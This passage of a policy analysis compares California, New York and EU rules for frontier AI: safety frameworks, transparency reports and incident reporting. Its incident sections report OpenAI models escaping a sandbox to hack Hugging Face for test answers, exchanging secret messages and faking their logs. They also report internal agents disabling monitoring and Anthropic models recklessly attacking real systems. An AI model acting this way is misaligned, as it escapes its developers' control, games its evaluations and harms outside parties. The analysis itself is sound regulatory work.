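The original ban may technically have been in force for eight days. The 2025 act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amending bill passed the Assembly on March 11, but BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that it reached the governor only on March 20 and that she signed it on March 27. The amendment moved the starting date to January 1, 2027.

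No official statement confirms that the ban took effect in between, so this is an inference from the dates. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a copy of the original section, marks it as effective on March 19. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the same date, but is weaker evidence because it lists the duties from the amended text. The ban can hardly have influenced a release during those eight days, because both houses had already voted to repeal it.

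### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has never required a licence for general-purpose models. It does require "high-risk" AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. These systems include certain tools for hiring or for identifying people from their faces. The provider assesses most of them itself, but some need an outside body. A general-purpose model does not need this assessment merely because it is powerful.

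For the most capable general-purpose models, the closest requirement to a licence application is a notification. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for the systemic-risk class, or of learning that it will. A model normally meets the condition when its training uses more than 10^25 operations.

The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. The ten thousand chips that would take about 116 days to reach the American threshold would pass the EU's in just under 12. A provider planning to run them for two months knows from the start that it will pass the EU threshold, so it cannot wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission.

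A provider can contest the classification in its notification. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission's decision determines which rules apply to the model, and the provider does not need a favourable answer to release it. Notification does give officials early warning that a powerful model is coming, which they could use to ask questions or prepare an evaluation.

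### Whether lifecycle duties replaced licensing

The table shows who would have decided in each case and what happened to the plan. It includes the EU's notification duty for comparison.

| Proposal or rule | Who decides | Test | When it applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | A new federal agency | Safety standards, including limits on dangerous capabilities | Work above a capability threshold | Congress did not enact it |
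| Marcus's safety review, 2023 | A reviewer comparable to the FDA | Safety of the product | Before widespread deployment | Congress did not enact it |
| Microsoft's licence, 2023 | A government regulator | Risk assessment and testing | From large training runs onwards | Congress did not enact it |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licence, 2023 | An independent oversight body | Company has programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | While developing advanced models | Congress did not enact it |
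| SB 1047, 2024 | Developer first, then a court if the state sues | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Before release or use beyond training and testing | Governor vetoed it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Developer first, then a court if the state sues | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Before release or most internal use | Legislature repealed it in 2026 |
| EU notification duty | Commission decides on the model's class, not its release | Normally more than 10^25 training operations | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | In force since August 2025 |

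Neither the United States nor the EU ever had a licensing system for frontier models, so lifecycle duties did not replace one. The American licences of 2023 remained proposals, and SB 1047, which would not have created a licence, never became law. The EU had no licence to give up when it adopted its code of practice.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to give the federal government information about them, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended a disclosure duty, so it does not support the view that policy moved from licensing to disclosure.

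New York is the only place that enacted a release ban and then repealed it, replacing it with rules on disclosure, risk management and incident reporting. Developers would have decided for themselves whether the ban applied to a model, subject to challenge in court. No official had the power to approve models, so the repeal did not end a licensing system.

"Replaced" is more defensible as a description of the political debate, because the kind of law that influential people were willing to support did change. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and senators from both parties were publicly discussing licences. Two years later, Altman rejected the idea of requiring government approval before release, and California passed a law built on disclosure.

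The earlier proposals for licensing and release bans already contained lifecycle duties, so the later laws did not invent these duties as a substitute. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework included incident reporting, and Marcus wanted monitoring and recalls. SB 1047 combined its release ban with yearly re-evaluation and audits, and the original RAISE Act required developers to review their safety protocols every year. Lawmakers kept many of these continuing duties and dropped the conditions on release.

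The same texts suggest that the people who proposed release gates expected models could change after release. The original RAISE Act required developers to test whether somebody could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computation or combining it with other software. Its yearly review had to account for "any changes to the capabilities" of the developer's models. The 2026 amendment keeps a yearly review and requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but it removes both earlier requirements along with the ban.

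## Risk assessment and disclosure over a model's life

The duties that lawmakers kept begin during a model's training and continue after its release. In California and New York, most of them depend on a document in which the developer describes its own methods. The EU code prescribes more of the method, and developers who follow it give officials a fuller account of the results.

### The framework a developer must follow

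Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework explains how the company deals with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

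- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

AGORA's copy of the Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. Four concern decisions about a particular model: the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards based on the test results, the use of outside assessors, and the review of results and safeguards before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. A fifth is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. For the other five, the developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, responds to critical safety incidents,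 applies recognized standards, makes sure its staff follow the framework, and keeps the framework up to date.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for it. One company could set its biological threshold at a model that can give useful help to a trained biologist, and another at a model that can guide a novice to a working weapon. Both would have described a threshold, but the second could release far more dangerous models without extra safeguards.

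Because the company must comply with what it has written, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company that promises to test each model every month breaks its framework if it misses a month, but if it promises to test "when appropriate", a breach is much harder to prove. Ziosi and colleagues include how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

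The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not define "material", and this rule does not require the developer to wait for publication before acting on the change. A company could apparently relax a threshold on March 1, release a model under the relaxed threshold on March 10 and publish the new framework on March 31. It would have to justify the change, but the Act sets no standard for the justification.

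### Transparency reports and internal-use summaries

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report contains the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but nothing that shows whether the model is dangerous.

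Under SB 53, large frontier developers must also include in their reports summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. They can publish this in a system card, the technical document many developers already release with a new model. The law sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

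Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The definition has no minimum number of users, so Anthropic seems to have deployed Claude Mythos Preview in this sense even though only selected organizations had access.

A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

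SB 53 requires a company to summarise "any" assessments it makes of internal risks. The word "any" weakens this duty, because the law doesn't set how often the company must assess those risks or how thoroughly. The company's framework must explain how it assesses them, so it can't ignore the subject, but what it writes there determines how much it has to summarise.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They don't need permission. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe in the published version what kind of information is missing and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. A reader might learn that a section on biological tests is incomplete, but not whether the missing results were reassuring.

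SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the required reports, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that had test results contradicting its statement cannot rely on sincerity alone.

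### What New York adds

New York copied nearly all of these rules. The New York State Senate's text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires it only to describe the developer's approach. Nobody has yet tested in practice how much more detail New York's wording requires.

New York also gives large developers less freedom over how often they submit internal-use summaries. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under California's SB 53, the company only has to inform the state of its schedule. New York also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents.

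New York's registration system has no counterpart in California, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners with at least 50%, and most large public companies have none. The office publishes the names of companies that have filed, so anyone can check whether a well-known developer is missing.

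The filing must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could ask for more than names and addresses. The Act also expressly allows the office to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks or publish more safety information. A later rule could expand registration into a broader duty to disclose.

### The EU code's assessment cycle

The EU code's equivalent of the state framework is the Safety and Security Framework. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the code, a signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

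For each systemic risk with defined severity levels, the framework must include the signatory's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The signatory must explain its assumptions and can give a range of dates or probabilities. Neither state law requires such a forecast.

Before placing a model on the market, the signatory must carry out a full risk assessment:

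1. It identifies the systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model, information from other sources and scenarios of how harm might occur. The tests must include open-ended ones, which might reveal behaviour that nobody expected. The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.
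3. It compares the results with its acceptance criteria, the standards in its framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may proceed only when it judges all the risks, separately and together, to be acceptable.

The acceptance criteria usually consist of risk tiers. For the four listed dangers, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also include a safety margin to allow for later capability gains, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around.

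Suppose a company sets a tier at completing 50% of a series of simulated cyberattacks and considers its current safeguards inadequate for models at that tier. Its new model completes 40%. If users of earlier models had used better tools to score about 15 percentage points higher than the company did in its own tests, the company could add a margin of that size. The adjusted score would be 55%, and the company could not release the model until it had improved its safeguards. With a margin of 5 points, it could release the same model immediately. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. This requirement is the closest that these laws and the code come to the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues proposed.

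### Model Reports, monitoring and updates

The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also contains the results of all relevant tests, an account of how the signatory tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and at least five randomly selected examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The examples let officials see what the model did instead of relying on a score.

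Another part of the report covers the next six months. The company describes the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further and how future versions may differ in capability. It must also identify any new safeguards it intends to introduce.

The AI Office should have the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim report must already contain the reasons for proceeding.

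The public sees much less of this than the Office does. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The state laws give outsiders a firmer right to a public document, though they give the regulator less to examine than the code does.

Between full assessments, signatories run simpler tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more computation at the time of use, or access to new tools. For instance, a company could rerun its automated cyber tests every two months and whenever it lets the model use new software. Poor results must lead to a deeper assessment.

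Monitoring continues until the company withdraws the model from the market. The code suggests collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. This duty does not apply if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process.

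A signatory must update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has seriously weakened. Under the code, these grounds can include material changes from "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", as well as better test methods, a serious incident or a near miss. Each update requires a new full assessment, though the signatory can reuse the parts that are still valid.

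If a developer changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. When something else triggers the update, the code gives the developer a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the trigger. Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip one if, for example, the model has not changed or a stronger model is due within a month.

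### Self-applied gates without a licence

A developer that has signed the EU code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable for further development, internal use and release, and must decide again before releasing a significant change. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But the developer itself writes the criteria, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed.

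The AI Office sees the reasoning but does not have to approve it. A signatory that uses an interim report may already be selling the model when the full report arrives. Officials who disagree with the reasoning can use their enforcement powers later, even if the signatory has followed the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

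Under the California and New York laws, a developer applies a risk-based limit to its own releases only if it puts one in its framework. It can remove that limit by amending the framework and publishing a justification, but it could not have removed SB 1047's statutory release ban this way.

New York's registration is a release gate too, but it isn't a licence, because no official has to say yes.

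### A model that changes twice in 2027

A hypothetical case shows how differently these duties apply as a model's capabilities change. Larkfield, a large frontier developer with an office in New York, has signed the EU code. In January 2027 it releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In April it releases an upgrade that makes the model much better at long reasoning. In July one of its customers, a security company, builds a scaffold that makes the upgraded model far better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

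| Date | Change | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | Larkfield releases the model | Transparency report due by that day | Full assessment due before release, Model Report by that day |
| April 13 | Larkfield releases the reasoning upgrade | New transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified" | New assessment and updated Model Report due before release |
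| July 6 | A customer builds a stronger scaffold | No new transparency report | Update due within a reasonable time once Larkfield learns of a material change |

Larkfield's EU duties began well before January. If training started on September 1, 2026, and Larkfield knew then that the run would pass 10^25 operations, it had to notify the Commission by September 15. If it did so that day, its framework was due by October 13. Larkfield also had to file its New York disclosure statement by January 1. If it uses an interim Model Report, the full report is due by February 9.

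It is unclear how the state laws apply in April, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "substantially modified". Both require a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same upgrade differently.

Suppose Larkfield used 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning for the upgrade, 5% of the original training compute, and the model's score on a cyber test rose from 20% to 45%. If Larkfield's framework requires a new report only when additional training exceeds 10% of the original compute, it doesn't have to publish one. It would have to if the framework instead required a report whenever the score on any dangerous-capability test rose by 10 points.

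An attorney general could argue that a model whose cyber score has more than doubled is substantially modified, regardless of the developer's framework. The transparency duty is in the statute itself, and neither Act makes the developer's criterion conclusive. But the legislature told developers to describe how they decide this, which suggests it expected them to have some discretion. A smaller frontier developer has even less guidance, because it must report substantial modifications but doesn't have to write a framework.

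The doubt would be greater if Larkfield had done no further training and had only allowed the January model to use ten times as many tokens per question. The weights would be the same, so Larkfield could argue that there was no modified version. The EU code expressly lists more computation at the time of use as a reason to update the Model Report if it materially changes the model's abilities.

New York can reduce this uncertainty more easily than California. Davis Polk lists rulemaking power among the main differences between the two laws, and New York's office could use that power to define "substantial modification".

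State officials might hear about the upgrade before the public does. If Larkfield's staff start using it in February and the company assesses the risk, a summary of that assessment belongs in its next quarterly submission. If Larkfield submits at the end of each quarter, both states would receive the summary by March 31, two weeks before release. In the EU, Larkfield must finish the updated Model Report before April 13, but has five business days after approving it internally to give the AI Office access. If it approves the report on April 12, the Office may not see it until April 19, six days after the upgrade goes on sale.

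In July, Larkfield has not trained or released anything. The customer has only added software around the model, so it has not trained a frontier model either, and neither company owes a transparency report under the state laws. Larkfield would have to retest the model only if its framework commits it to responding to this kind of evidence.

The ban on misleading statements still has some effect. Suppose Larkfield stated in its April system card that the model could not attack a well-defended network, and the customer shows on July 20 that the model can do so in its new scaffold. If Larkfield repeats the claim in August, it will struggle to argue that it acted reasonably. But neither law expressly requires it to correct the old card.

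The July change gave the model new tools and a new use, so under the EU code it is a ground for updating the Model Report if it is material. Larkfield must reassess the risks and restrict or withdraw the model if they are no longer acceptable. The code sets no fixed deadline, and the duty starts only when Larkfield becomes aware of the change. How soon that happens depends on how good its monitoring is. If Larkfield misses the evidence, the next regular update would normally be due in October, six months after the April report.

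### How developers account for changes to their frameworks

All of these duties rely on documents that companies can revise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether someone reading only a company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change to a commitment, and the direction of that change. The study collected the public versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven of them, covering 710 commitments.

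Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. For 252 of these changes (64%), the account did not tell readers what had happened to the commitment. It mentioned the commitment or its general type in 134 of these cases, but did not mention even the type in the other 118 (30% of all 392 changes).

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Accounts of the revisions left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind originally illustrated its threshold for models that speed up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

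Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. The accounts missed 60% of changes in the three pairs completed before January 1, 2026, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to estimate the law's effect, and the two groups include different companies.

These figures don't measure how often companies break the law, because a company can comply with a general explanation that leaves out many individual changes. SB 53 requires the modified framework and a justification, and the EU code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with all edits marked, would also show these changes. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, for which it did not identify 58 of 86 material changes in its account.

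xAI's revisions come closest to a possible legal problem. The company published no account of any of its four revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 that made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their statutory frameworks. Whether xAI broke that rule depends on facts the study does not establish, such as whether the revised document was the framework the company used to comply with the Act.

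Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from the better-known safety policy Zhu compared. The framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the texts of the first three. Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of the changes but can't check it against the originals.

The percentages also depend on Zhu's method. When Zhu counted changes by section of a framework instead of by individual commitment, the share that accounts failed to identify fell from 64% to 49%. Claude models did much of the coding, including all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's final codes on whether an account had fully or partly announced a change. They matched much more closely on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more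 reliable than the 64% one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. SB 53 does not expressly require any of the three. The lack of clear thresholds is a bigger problem for signatories of the EU code, which requires measurable tiers for its four listed risks.

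Readers also can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

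## Reporting of safety incidents

Frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer expects from a model and how it plans to control the risks, while an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, sometimes because the model could do more than the developer expected. California's legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that prompt reporting would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

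### How an event becomes a report

An incident duty works through five steps:

1. An event occurs, such as a model breaking into another company's computers.
2. The developer notices the event and traces it to its own model.
3. The developer decides whether the event meets the legal definition.
4. If it does, the developer reports it by the deadline.
5. The authority reviews the report, and may act on it or share what it has learned.

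If the developer misses an event or judges it too minor to report, the authority receives nothing and has no decision to review. A company with weak monitoring will tend to file fewer reports than one that looks hard for problems, so a lack of reports doesn't show that a company's models are behaving well.

California and New York also accept reports from the public, which helps if the victim of an attack notices it before the developer does. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

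### Definitions and deadlines

SB 53's term for the events that developers must report, "critical safety incident", covers four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

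Under SB 53, only the deception category covers incidents that have not yet harmed anyone. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt as a result. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident.

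The EU's definition is broader. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The fixed deadlines come from the code of practice, so they apply only to companies that have signed it. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which Article 3 does not list separately.

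| Rule | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
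| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |
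| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | becomes aware that its model was involved |

The 24-hour warnings go to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. The EU code allows less time to report a cyberattack than a death, probably because an attack may still be spreading.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer sees strange network traffic on March 1, has good reason by March 3 to think its model has attacked a hospital's computers, and confirms this on March 20. A signatory of the EU code would have to report by March 8 if it knew on March 3 that its model was involved. In New York, if the attack met the definition of a safety incident, the report would be due on March 6, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the period. In California,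 the deadline could be March 18 or April 4, because SB 53 does not specify whether March 3 or March 20 counts as the date of discovery.

The reports also differ in content. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena object that this would leave out most of what officials need to know, such as how hard the model's restrictions were to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there were earlier warnings.

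Under the EU code, the first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and the company's response and recommendations. If the company doesn't yet know something, it can say so. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns that the company's monitoring has found.

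### Who may see the reports

The public cannot obtain the reports under California's or New York's public records law. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The office's yearly summary must combine the incidents and leave out names. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the summary may have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company it describes.

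New York's office has more freedom to share information. It may send other government bodies both incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management information. SB 53's sharing clause mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not the internal-use summaries. New York's yearly report, which starts in 2028, can also recommend changes to the law.

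In the EU, companies send reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the reports, and the code's section on incidents does not require companies to publish a version of them. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make companies less reluctant to report. The state laws have no equivalent statement.

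### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of these duties came in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI was internally evaluating how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

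KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

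Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on July 16 but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test several days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, and disclosed the connection on July 21. Every deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows, but in this case the victim noticed the incident first.

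About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a later complaint by California's attorney general, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate.

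### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. For three of the four categories, this is easy to explain:

- **Weights:** The published accounts do not describe anyone accessing a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.
- **Catastrophic harm:** The known damage was nowhere near $1 billion or 50 casualties.
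- **Loss of control:** OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the category requires death or bodily injury.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it does not require an injury. The event must meet all three conditions to fall into this category.

One condition is that the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. KQED reported more broadly that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the condition was arguably met.

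The models must also have used deceptive techniques against their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The faked logs reported in August are much stronger evidence of deception. SB 53 does not define deception, but the EU code's definition includes behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, which seems to cover a false activity log.

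The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the incident fell far short of mass casualties or enormous damage. But the law requires evidence of increased risk, not harm on that scale. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control, and the agents had done both. When a capable model breaks into a company and falsifies its logs, that is at least some evidence that a more damaging attack has become more likely.

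California's position was therefore defensible on August 10, but the case for requiring a report grew stronger afterwards. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the deception test.

Another disclosure may fit the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The evaluation exception may not apply, because the company was already using those agents. OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but outsiders can't easily check because the reports are confidential.

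### The same facts in New York and the EU

The RAISE Act was not in force in July 2026. If it had been, the same arguments about deception would have applied, because the definition is the same. Counting from July 21, the latest date OpenAI could have made the connection, a report would have been due on July 24 in New York, compared with August 5 in California.

The EU code covers the incident more clearly. It gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, whether or not anyone is injured, and it has no exception for evaluations. OpenAI has signed the code, so it had to report by July 26 at the latest. The duty was already binding, although the Commission could not enforce it until August 2. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU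 of the hack under the AI Act. The company therefore appears to have reported to the EU an event that California did not consider reportable.

It is less certain that the AI Act itself required this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incident. There are at least two reasons for doubt. First, the code gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict, and a break-in that does little damage may not count as serious harm to property, though access to personal data could raise a question of fundamental rights. Second, one of the models was unreleased, and many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market. However, signatories of the code have agreed to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development.

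### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

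In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

SB 53 covers these incidents even less clearly than the Hugging Face hack. Nobody reported an injury, and the fourth category, which requires deception, does not apply either. Yet a malicious package in a public repository could have infected anyone who installed it. Anthropic has also signed the EU code, which would have required it to report each break-in within five days if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. It could have combined similar incidents in one report, as long as it met the deadline for the first.

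The difference between the two companies' cases shows a weakness in using deception to decide which incidents must be reported. A model that openly attacks an outside company can be as dangerous as one that hides the attack, but only the hidden attack can be reportable in California before anyone is hurt.

### California's response

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that there was more work to do. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it.

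His claim is plausible. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on it. The Hugging Face hack involved both, and neither required deception or injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a very similar definition, which the 2026 amendment replaced with the one in California's SB 53. Lawmakers therefore narrowed the duty to report incidents when they removed the ban on release.

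Wiener also joined Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Illinois representative Daniel Didech in calling for an industry-wide safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them describing the agents' behaviour as a "warning shot".

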